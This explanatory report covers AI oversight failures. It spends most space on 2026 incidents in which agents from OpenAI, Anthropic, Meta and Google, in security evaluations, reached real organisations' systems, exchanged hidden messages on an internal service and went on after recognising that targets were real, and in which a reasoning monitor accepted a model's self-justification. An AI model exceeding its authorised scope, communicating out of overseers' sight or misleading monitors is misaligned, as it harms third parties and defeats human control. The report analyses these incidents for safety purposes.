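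Somebody then has to decide where people should check. Li and colleagues suggest spacing checks according to how reliable each step is. If a step is correct with probability *p* whenever the earlier steps were, and a stretch of work should be entirely correct with probability at least *τ*, the longest stretch is

L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down.

With *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5, that gives 13 steps. For a task of 100 steps, Li and colleagues calculate that eight checks, each able to repair 99 per cent of faulty stretches, leave at most a 3.8 per cent chance that at least one check lets an error through. A single check at the end lets an error through at most 1 per cent of the time. However, the model assumes that a reviewer can untangle 100 steps as reliably as 13, and it leaves out harm done before the final check. They recommend checking before any irreversible action.

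### Overseers who know an earlier version

People who work with a system for months learn when to trust it. After an update, even expert users may be unable to explain why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley introduced the term *update opacity* for this problem. For example, a doctor may have known that a diagnostic model overstated the risk for young patients. If a young patient gets a lower score after an update, the doctor doesn't know whether the patient's risk is lower or the update changed the scoring.

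Hatherley's definition concerned versions of a model. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, extend it to the whole system, because changes to data pipelines, thresholds, interfaces and oversight procedures can also alter an output or what it means. By their definition, the shift lead at the screening company would face update opacity if someone moved the router's cut-off, even if the model stayed the same.

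They describe three ways the problem can arise. The information may not exist, because nobody logged the change. It may exist where the user can't get to it in time, as when a clinician would have to search technical documentation during an emergency. Or the user may receive it in a form too detailed or too abstract to act on. Better explanations of single outputs don't solve the problem, since they describe the current version but not how it differs from the last.

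A more accurate model can make its overseers' work worse, as this invented example shows. The screening company's reviewers see the model's verdicts on 1,000 messages. They have learned that it is wrong on all 200 long messages and right on the rest, so they judge the long ones themselves, getting 90 per cent right, and accept the other verdicts. A new version is right on every long message but wrong on 150 short ones that contain slang.

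| | Model alone | Model and reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 800 right | 980 right |
| New version, reviewers keep their old habits | 850 right | 830 right |
| New version, reviewers have learned its errors | 850 right | 985 right |

Right after the update, the reviewers still spend their time on long messages, which no longer need it, and accept 150 wrong verdicts. Their old habits would still have worked if all 150 of the new version's errors had been on long messages.

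Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, tested this effect with people. They called an update *compatible* if it causes no negative flips, so that what users have learned remains valid. According to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter paper on the same work, participants made 150 decisions with advice from an AI classifier. At the 75th decision, the researchers replaced the classifier, which was 80 per cent accurate, with one that was 85 per cent accurate.

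Compatible updates improved the team's performance, but incompatible ones reduced it below that of participants who kept the less accurate classifier, because people had to learn a new pattern of errors. Performance later settled again. The researchers also found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes classification tasks. More training data made the classifiers more accurate, but compatibility could still be surprisingly low. They proposed penalising new errors during training, an approach similar to Yan and colleagues' later focal distillation.

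The experiment is old, and its classifiers made errors in patterns simple enough for people to learn within a few dozen decisions. Users of a language model may never learn its errors that accurately, in which case an update would disrupt less. They may also take much longer to notice that what they've learned is wrong. The result shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in present systems.

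More recent experiments have mostly studied trust. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. It also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that merely telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures. A notice that says only "the model has been updated" could therefore restore an overseer's confidence without giving any reason for it.

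### Which changes an overseer needs to hear about

Ferrario and Hatherley propose that maintainers track several properties of an AI system and set two kinds of limit. A change that crosses the outer limit requires escalation or is not allowed at all. Maintainers still tell users about a smaller change if it crosses a disclosure threshold, which can differ between groups of users. Ferrario and Hatherley reject both staying silent about changes and telling users about every one. They also reject freezing the system, because the world it works in continues to change.

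The screening company might tell reviewers whenever the model's accuracy on a recognisable kind of message moves by more than five percentage points. If accuracy on Spanish messages fell from 94 to 85 per cent, the company would tell the reviewers, who could then read those messages more carefully. If accuracy on English messages rose from 91 to 93 per cent, the company would only log the change. The shift lead would have a different threshold, perhaps a 20 per cent change in the length of the queue.

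This is more useful than a general notice because the overseer can do something differently in response. If the new errors are scattered among messages with nothing in common, reviewers won't know what to look for, and the company would do better to read a larger random sample for a while or delay the update. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate their scheme with a medical example but do not test it on users. Their scheme also depends on maintainers measuring the right properties in advance, which OpenAI had failed to do with sycophancy.

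### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Agents in training and testing had begun to leave each other messages on an internal service meant for distributing software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the signs reached different people, and those with the authority to respond lacked part of the context.

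| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI's list of key events records no decision |
| 27 June | A security monitor raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents used the board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
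| 5 July | After the service failed, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | They took it offline and added protections |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nothing; agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | |
| 19 July | A monitor raised another alert | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

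The monitor worked in June. It raised an alert, and the people who investigated correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. They then had to judge whether the activity was dangerous. This was probably harder because agents in such evaluations are supposed to behave like attackers, so finding the source could seem to explain the activity.

The handoff failed more clearly on 5 and 6 July. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had described it in June. Yet OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance. They treated the compromised service as a security fault, repaired it, and let the evaluations resume two days after the alert.

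The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were getting out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* attributes the May observation only to an internal team. The difference matters because one team in a company can know something without the people who need the information knowing it. The Next Web's headline also goes further than OpenAI, which concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have left two weeks to investigate before the intrusion, but the investigation might not have found enough to prevent it.

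OpenAI has since changed its rules for all four parts of the route from alert to decision:

- *Who receives it.* Monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions notify security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour.
- *What context comes with it.* A new protocol will specify which teams must take part, because security staff may not recognise a problem with a model's behaviour and researchers may not recognise an intrusion.
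- *Who may stop the system.* Staff who receive a page can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The protocol will also settle who can approve a restart.
- *What happens if nobody answers.* OpenAI is building software to end an evaluation automatically when staff don't respond within a short time.

The most important change is that staff should now pause an evaluation after an alert unless they can clear the alert. In June, the evaluation continued unless somebody decided to stop it. The new default causes more needless pauses when most alerts are false. If one alert in a hundred is real, as in the earlier detector example, pausing every time is worthwhile only if a real event does more than about a hundred times the harm of a needless pause. That is easy to believe for a possible break-in at another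 company. But a 30-minute limit also gives tired staff a reason to call an alert false just before time runs out, so somebody should review cleared alerts as well as missed ones.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the records of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports OpenAI's claim that, in the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a real incident in September, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

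Those times are good, but the replay tests only detection, and OpenAI built the system after learning what happened in July. In June, its staff had an alert and made the wrong decision. The September incident is better evidence because a person had to respond during the training run. A fuller test would send a realistic, ambiguous alert to staff who don't know it is a drill and record whether they pause the run.

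### When every machine asks at once

Pausing is a safe default for an evaluation on a server, but a car that pauses in the middle of a junction blocks traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 electricity customers and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service.

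Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused a sudden rise in requests, creating a backlog that delayed replies and added to the congestion. This account of the backlog comes from Waymo, which did not give the number of requests, the number of workers or the waiting times. The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for the company's passenger service, said it was looking into the incident.

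A hypothetical fleet of 800 cars and ten remote workers shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Each worker needs one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 600 an hour. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every four hours, which makes 200 requests an hour. During a power cut, each car meets an unlit traffic light it is unsure about after every 15 minutes of driving. If the cars never had to wait, they would make 3,200 requests an hour. Because the workers can still answer only 600, the average car drives for 15 minutes and then waits for about 65, and around 650 of the 800 cars are stopped at any moment.

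Doubling the number of workers would cut the wait to about 25 minutes but leave some 500 cars stopped. Staffing for the average day fails because the requests have a common cause and arrive together. Since hundreds of these requests are nearly identical, a worker who could notify the whole fleet that the lights are out in a district would prevent most of them. Workers could also respond first to cars that are blocking a junction or an ambulance.

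Waymo chose a remedy of this kind. It said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would revise the confirmation procedure to suit the size of its fleet. Fewer requests would shorten the queues, but people would also check fewer of the cars' decisions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often remote workers had told a car not to go when it was about to, which Waymo's explanation did not include.

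## The 2026 test environments that were connected to the internet

Unlike Waymo's cars, which could ask a person before moving, the models in security tests that several AI companies commissioned in 2026 worked for hours without any person taking part. The people responsible for the tests were also wrong about where the models were working.

Irregular, an Israeli company with about 50 employees, tests AI models for security risks before release. It simulates a company's network and sets the model a *capture-the-flag* task, in which the model must find a piece of information hidden on another machine. Some of these simulated networks had an internet connection that Irregular had not intended. In a small number of runs, models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used this connection to reach the systems of real organisations.

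### What each party believed

Anthropic wrote in the prompt for each test that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, which was false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and states that neither side knew about the open connection until late July.

| Party | What it took to be true | What was true |
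|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The test machines had no internet access | Some of them had it |
| Irregular | The environment was sealed, and no real organisation used the invented target's name | The connection was open, and the name matched a real web domain |
| The model | According to its prompt, everything it could reach was part of a simulation | Some of the systems belonged to outsiders |
| The organisations affected | Nothing unusual was happening | A model had gained access to their systems |

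Telling the model in the prompt that it was offline did not cut off its internet access, and it gave the model a wrong process model that was hard to correct. These exercises often contain realistic detail, so a model told it is offline can explain almost any sign of the real internet as a good imitation.

Anthropic's models handled those signs differently. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in all four of its runs that the system it had reached was real, but continued. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was in 2026. An internal research model concluded that it was working in a copy of the entire internet, later realised that it wasn't, and stopped.

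In July, Anthropic took this reasoning largely at face value and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. It had changed its mind by 9 September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and now thinks it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the run were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

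Correct information would therefore probably have stopped some of these runs but not others. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a sealed environment, so the mistake about the connection mattered regardless of the models' own faults.

### Why it went on for months

The earliest incident Anthropic reported in July dated from April, but in August it found another from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Models therefore had unintended internet access, at least at times, for about half a year.

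Nobody had properly checked the environment's outbound connections before the tests began. If a program inside it had tried to open a public web page, a reply would have shown that the environment was connected to the internet. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later cited time pressure, as the company typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. That pressure may explain why nobody thought of the check, but there was time to run it, since it takes only a few seconds.

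No one watched most of the tests live. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. It found its first three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. A random sample would have needed about 55,000 of those runs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and adds that the trouble usually began after hundreds of steps. Someone who read only the start of an affected transcript would usually have seen an ordinary exercise.

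Irregular writes that existing monitoring tools also flag most of the attacks its tests call for, so security software was little help. For any test that should have been offline, outside connections were a better signal. The only one allowed was the connection to the model itself, so a monitor could have raised an alarm at the first other connection without judging whether the model's behaviour looked hostile.

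Some of the models also recorded the problem. Opus 4.7 wrote four times in its reasoning that its target was real. Anthropic stored that reasoning, but nobody read it until July. According to Anthropic's summary, the model in the January incident attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A working stop command that also alerted a person might have warned someone six months earlier.

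No one outside complained either. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it reported in July, and neither had noticed anything.

### How the news travelled

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which had started in a different test environment. The disclosure finally prompted Anthropic to search its own records for something similar.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
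|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and halts all its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, one of which it can't reach |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
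| August | Meta and Irregular make public statements |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports the January incident |
| Mid-September | Google's confirmation becomes public |

So OpenAI learned what its own models had done in Irregular's tests eight days after publishing the disclosure that set off the search. Each company passed the news on within a few days, much faster than the 29 days or more that OpenAI took to warn Services Australia. But the news reached OpenAI by accident. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, nothing else in these accounts would have prompted Anthropic to look in July.

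OpenAI (2026) describes a case very like one of Anthropic's. OpenAI had told the models they had no internet access, the invented target's name matched a real domain, and a model exploited the real website. Meta reported that a pre-release version of its Muse Spark 1.1 had accessed information and changed a website's database in early July, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had confirmed a case from May in which a Gemini model reached systems at three companies. Google's models stopped when they recognised that a website was real, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026).

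If someone had noticed Anthropic's April incident at the time, and Irregular had then checked every customer's connection, the Google and Meta incidents could have been avoided.

Once the companies knew, legal questions slowed their response. *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם*, a Hebrew article published by Globes in August, describes days spent working out what had happened while each AI company investigated its own part. Lawyers for all sides had to consider whether Irregular could share its logs and the transcripts of the models' reasoning. Such material is sensitive for good reason. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, puts an AI company's internal incidents in the most sensitive of its four classes of information, along with details of how the company trains its models. But Irregular could give a customer a first warning, such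 as "your tests between these dates may have had internet access", without sharing this material or disclosing anything about another customer's model.

### Where the accounts differ

Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario and writes that all the later disclosures concern the issue Anthropic first made public on 30 July. Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios, and only one involved the matching name.

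Both accounts could be right if Irregular means only the incident that several of its customers shared, which is the one it mainly discusses. Irregular could fix a single faulty scenario by withdrawing it, but if the fault lay in network settings that several scenarios used, every scenario with those settings needed checking. Anthropic's account suggests the settings were at fault, because a coincidence of names can't explain how models in the other two scenarios got online.

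Irregular also gives no total, though it was the only company to work with all four AI developers and so was best placed to count the incidents. It writes of "a handful of cases" and "a few of our customers", and gives a rate below 1 in 10,000 without saying how many simulations it ran. That rate could mean two incidents or two hundred. Irregular wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment before publishing, yet Google's confirmation came about a month later. Either Irregular didn't regard Google's case as relevant or it didn't yet know about it.

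The explanations of the cause have changed too. In its August account, Irregular cited a human oversight in choosing the name and unintended internet access. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, published on 23 September, reports that the company accepted part of the responsibility, citing its own wrong "internet exit" setting and a particular setup in its customers' software that disrupted communication between the companies. It's unclear whether this means communication between people or between computers. On 3 November, according to EconoTimes, Lahav told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected this the same day. He presumably meant the day the company learned of it, since the affected runs are months apart.

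According to Lahav's version, Irregular could have found the error by checking its own settings. According to the September version, each company's part may have looked right to the people who maintained it, and only the combination left the connection open. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" and Irregular's promise of a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup both fit the September version better. But none of these accounts quotes what the companies had agreed, so outsiders can't tell whether each expected the other to close the connection.

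A smaller mismatch concerns what the models were told about their targets. Irregular writes that the instructions in the shared scenario included the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Anthropic writes that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. These statements are compatible, because giving a model its target's address does not forbid it to look elsewhere.

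### A test with intended access

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident in the same weeks. Its staff knew the internet connection was open because they had opened it to let agents download tools, as real attackers do. OpenAI's account of the incident relays what the institute told it.

| | Irregular's tests, as Anthropic ran them | The institute's test |
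|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Unintended | Intended |
| What the prompt included about the internet | A false statement that there was none | No rules for using it |
| What the prompt included about targets | No limits on where to search | The permitted networks, and several forbidden systems |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, prompted by another company's disclosure | The institute, through its own monitoring |
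| Time from first known incident to discovery | About three months for the April case, seven for the January case | At most three days |

The institute's test began on 25 July. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test's scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved a model from another company. Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the test.

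The institute had specified which networks agents could attack, but not what they could do on the internet while trying to reach them. It regards this omission as a possible contributing cause. A contract for a test environment therefore has to state what the internet connection may be used for, as well as whether there is one. A rule such as "You may download published software, but you may not create accounts or contact any other system" would have covered much of what went wrong.

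The institute's much faster discovery suggests that live monitoring works, though its staff also had an obvious reason to watch a connection they had opened themselves. But they did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days after the discovery, whereas Irregular had warned OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic.

### What the remedies would change

Irregular has promised to document each test's setup, assumptions and parameters and to agree on them with the customer. This would reveal a disagreement before the test, but the document can be wrong, as Anthropic's prompt was, so somebody still has to compare it with the running system.

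Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to confirm, before each evaluation, that the environment has no internet access unless the two sides have arranged it. It admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. However, one evaluation can include thousands of runs, and a setting can change between them, so an automatic check at the start of every run would be safer. Anthropic could also run this check itself, since its model already operates the test machines. The result would then not depend on what either company believed the other had done.

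Irregular also plans to recheck its scenarios before each run for invented names that now match real ones. This is worthwhile because anyone can register a new domain at any time, but someone could still register a matching one an hour after the check. Domain endings such as .test and .example would remove the risk, because internet standards reserve them so that nobody can register names under them. However, a model may recognise these endings and behave differently, which would make the test less realistic.

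Neither remedy would show which past runs had been exposed. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the company found them only while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If every run had a stored record of its network settings, the company could have looked up the exposed runs directly. Irregular could have used the same records to list the affected customers and give a total.

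Anthropic's guidance on prompts is promising. It advises testers to state which targets and actions are in scope, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the environment turns out to be connected. Some evidence suggests that clearer prompts help. Anthropic gave its recent models more than 1,700 routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes, with something useful left outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that the models looked or went outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of cases, but in about 2 per cent or less when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules. Those tasks didn't ask the model to attack anything, so the effect may be smaller in security tests. Even a 2 per cent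 rate is too high to rely on prompts alone when a test runs thousands of times.

Anthropic also requires testers to confirm that each challenge can be solved. Both Opus 4.7 and the internal research model turned to outside systems after they had trouble reaching the simulated target. That trouble was also a fault in the test, and nobody noticed it.

Live monitoring would add protection, but how much depends on its design. Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. To correct such a mistake, a monitor needs its own information about the environment, such as the network log. Newer models reduce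 the danger but don't remove it. In a simulated test with no solution inside its stated scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI has promised to review how it approves internet access, sets stop conditions and handles notices of incidents in outside tests. Irregular is preparing a white paper on safe testing but had not announced a publication date by early November.

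Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate all four of its incidents for an initial eight weeks, which can be extended. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic, which concerns the company's use of AI in its own research, is separate from this inquiry. Anthropic says METR may see a wide range of its transcripts and question employees, who are free to share confidential information. That should allow METR to test Anthropic's conclusions about its models. METR would also need Irregular's configuration records and the messages in which Anthropic and Irregular agreed on the setup to establish whether the connection stayed open because of a wrong setting or a misunderstanding.

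## Why organisations leave these gaps

Either a wrong setting or a misunderstanding left Irregular's test networks open. Irregular and Anthropic both assumed the connection was closed, and neither properly checked it. Gaps like this often occur where two groups' work meets, and the computer scientist Melvin Conway offered an explanation for them in the 1960s.

### Systems that copy their makers

In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), Conway argued that an organisation can only produce designs that copy how its people communicate, a claim Fred Brooks later named *Conway's law*. If two teams never talk, nobody designs the connection between their parts with both in mind.

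Organisations leave these gaps partly because people cannot keep up with all their colleagues and still finish their work. A group of *n* people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people can form 45 pairs and 100 people can form 4,950. Organisations therefore restrict who talks to whom, usually along lines of command. Conway thought managers made this worse by dividing a design among too many people before anybody understood the whole. In his view, they did this because they would look incompetent if they missed a deadline without having used all the available staff.

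The invented screening company and the outside firm communicate through a sales contract and a page of documentation, which describes a score between 0 and 1. That score is the only connection between their parts of the system. Both sides agree on its format, but the firm doesn't know about the cut-off of 0.8.

The *Harvard Business Review* rejected Conway's paper because, he recalls, he had not proved his thesis. The complaint was fair, and researchers took decades to find a way to measure whether the people who need to talk to each other do so.

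### Measuring who needs to talk

Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (2013), used a measure called *socio-technical congruence*. It is the share of developers' coordination needs that some form of contact meets. They calculated the needs from company records:

CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ.

TA is a table of which developer changed which files, and TD counts how often each pair of files changed together in earlier tasks. The result, CR, has a number for each pair of developers, and any number above zero means the two need to coordinate.

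Suppose Ana works on the router file, Ben on the review queue file and Chloe on the monthly report file. The router and queue files have changed together six times, the queue and report files twice, and the router and report files never. Ana and Ben therefore need to coordinate, as do Ben and Chloe. If only Ana and Ben belong to the same team, congruence by team is 1/2, because one of the two pairs that need to coordinate shares a team.

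Cataldo and Herbsleb applied the measure at a maker of data-storage systems and at a company that wrote software for cars. They counted a file as failing if developers changed it to fix a fault found after release or, for the car software, in the final stages of testing.

| | Storage company | Car-software company |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 114, in 8 teams | 380, in 37 teams |
| Period studied | 39 months | 65 months |
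| Range of congruence by team | 0.156 to 0.421 | 0.009 to 0.891 |
| Fall in a file's estimated chance of failing, from the bottom of that range to the top | 18.6% | 7.6% |
| New coordination needs per developer each month | 2.9 out of 27.2 | 5.3 out of 25.8 |

Developers at both companies also finished tasks sooner when congruence was higher. At the storage company, where the researchers could read chat logs and task comments, communication through those channels was also associated with fewer failures.

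These findings are associations, and other factors mattered more. Files were less likely to fail if the files linked to them were also linked to one another. Moving from the lowest to the highest value on that measure was associated with a fall in the estimated chance of failure of 71.6 per cent at the storage company and 90.4 per cent at the other company. The team-based measure of congruence also counts two people as coordinating merely because they share a team.

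The last row of the table helps explain why notices go to the wrong people. About a tenth of a storage developer's coordination needs, and a fifth of a car-software developer's, had not existed the month before. A contact list complete in January would have been badly out of date by spring. Congruence by team also fell over the life of both projects, as the work moved away from the divisions managers had set at the start.

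Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues (2021) found no benefit in a larger study, *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*. They checked whether developers in 25 large open-source projects who worked on the same or related files also communicated through mailing lists or issue trackers. The degree of this match, or congruence, had no relation to the number of bugs or to how much code developers rewrote, at the time or later. They concluded that any effect of congruence was orders of magnitude smaller than that of other factors, and that improving it was not worth much effort.

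The two results may be compatible. Open-source developers mostly discuss their work in public, so someone can learn of a change by reading a thread without replying, and the measure would record no contact. Mauerer and colleagues suggest that an effect might exist between units larger than files. Still, the positive evidence comes from two companies and does not establish Conway's law as a cause of software faults.

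Neither study covered boundaries between companies, where the formula would miss the worst cases. The support team's program that suspends users has never changed in the same task as the outside firm's model, because the two belong to different companies and the firm doesn't know the program exists. TD would therefore contain a zero for that pair, and the formula would show no need for the two companies to talk.

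Distance makes coordination slower as well as less frequent. Herbsleb and Mockus found in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* that tasks split between sites took about two and a half times as long as similar tasks done at a single site.

### What developers told interviewers

In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations. The people who built a model usually hadn't collected its data, and some found out about a change to a data source only when it affected their model. Model teams that used their own company's data almost never got an agreement to receive it in a stable form, because they had little power over the team that owned it.

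Often no team took clear responsibility for testing the finished product. Members of model teams said their job ended when they delivered an accurate model, while several product teams had no plan for testing the whole system or tested it haphazardly. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any measurements from their products in use. Teams also caused confusion by using the same words differently. A data scientist may use "performance" to mean accuracy, but many software engineers take it to mean speed.

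At several organisations the researchers could interview only one person, and they spoke to few managers and no data specialists, so their account comes mostly from people who received the unannounced changes. A data team might have explained that nobody had told it who was using its tables.

Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States, working in areas such as health and lending. Of these, 92 per cent had experienced at least one *data cascade*, in which an early problem with data causes problems that grow downstream. Organisations rewarded work on models and neglected work on data, including the documentation that another organisation would need. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers about guidelines for responsible AI. Many thought the questions in the guidelines were the responsibility of whoever came before or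 after them in the supply chain. Dividing a system into modules lets engineers work without knowing the whole, but it also gives them a reason to see the whole as someone else's concern.

All three studies describe a period when many organisations trained their own models. Teams that rent a model today usually have less bargaining power. One organisation in Nahar and colleagues' sample had outsourced its model to four data scientists at another company, and although relations were distant, the customer had more bargaining power than the supplier. A small company that rents a model from a large AI provider can't expect the provider to negotiate over each release.

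Newer evidence about such teams is thinner. Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops still said they had no plan for when monitoring found a deviation. Iyer compared three hypothetical teams: one that writes ordinary software, one that adds some AI, and one whose product consists mainly of agents. For each team, Iyer assessed whether its procedures would detect a given failure, contain it and bring it to someone who could act. The agent team had the most serious gaps, and the worst arose where another team's software treated the agents' uncertain output as fact.

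### The problem of many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the phrase *the problem of many hands* to computing in 1996. When many people contribute to a harm, each contribution may be small or reasonable, and it is hard to hold anyone responsible. In the invented example, the firm's engineers corrected inflated scores, the router's engineers chose a sensible cut-off, the purchasing department negotiated a fair contract, and the shift lead kept the queue moving. They had all done their work, but nobody had the job of checking that 0.8 still meant what it used to.

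Iyer cites Australia's *Robodebt* scheme, which used an automated process to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It averaged people's income over a period and treated the average as their actual earnings in each fortnight. For example, a woman might earn 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income for the other half. Her average would be 500 dollars a fortnight, so the system would count 500 dollars of undeclared income in each fortnight she was out of work. The yearly total would be right, and the debt calculation would be too if the fortnightly figures were real. The scheme raised about 1.76 billion dollars in unlawful debts. Iyer acknowledges that it used simple arithmetic rather than a learned model, but a program that treats a model's estimate as a measurement makes the same mistake.

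Courts can assign responsibility after a failure. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot invented, although the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Such a ruling establishes who must pay, but not which employee should have checked the chatbot's answers against the policy.

### When silence is cheaper

The maintainer pays for giving notice, but the benefits go to others. Suppose the outside firm would spend £1,000 of its engineers' time describing the recalibration and answering questions, and the notice would save 50 customers an average of £400 each. The customers would gain £20,000 in total, and the firm would break even if it recovered 5 per cent of that through renewed contracts or a better reputation. A modest contractual penalty for failing to give notice could therefore be enough to change its behaviour. But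 the engineers' time may be the smaller part of the cost. The firm would also be admitting that the old scores were wrong, and a customer might ask for money back.

Trade secrecy is a weaker excuse than it seems for not telling customers about changes to a model. A provider may have good reasons not to reveal how it trained the model, but customers mostly need to know how the output has changed. Secrecy causes more trouble after something has gone wrong, when investigators need logs and transcripts, as the lawyers in the Irregular case found.

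An organisation can also leave employees unsure whom they may warn. A week after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff, they sent its safety oversight bodies a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argue that conduct considered normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal, and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. They also deny being the source of a leak to the press. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, so it can't settle whether the dismissals were justified. But if staff don't know which conversations with outside experts are allowed, some will probably ask permission before giving a warning, and others will say nothing.

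### Release pressure

Deadlines leave people less time to notice a problem and make it harder to report. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Straits Times, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the company's agents attacked other organisations. The employees worried that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to an AI-generated summary that accompanies the article, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

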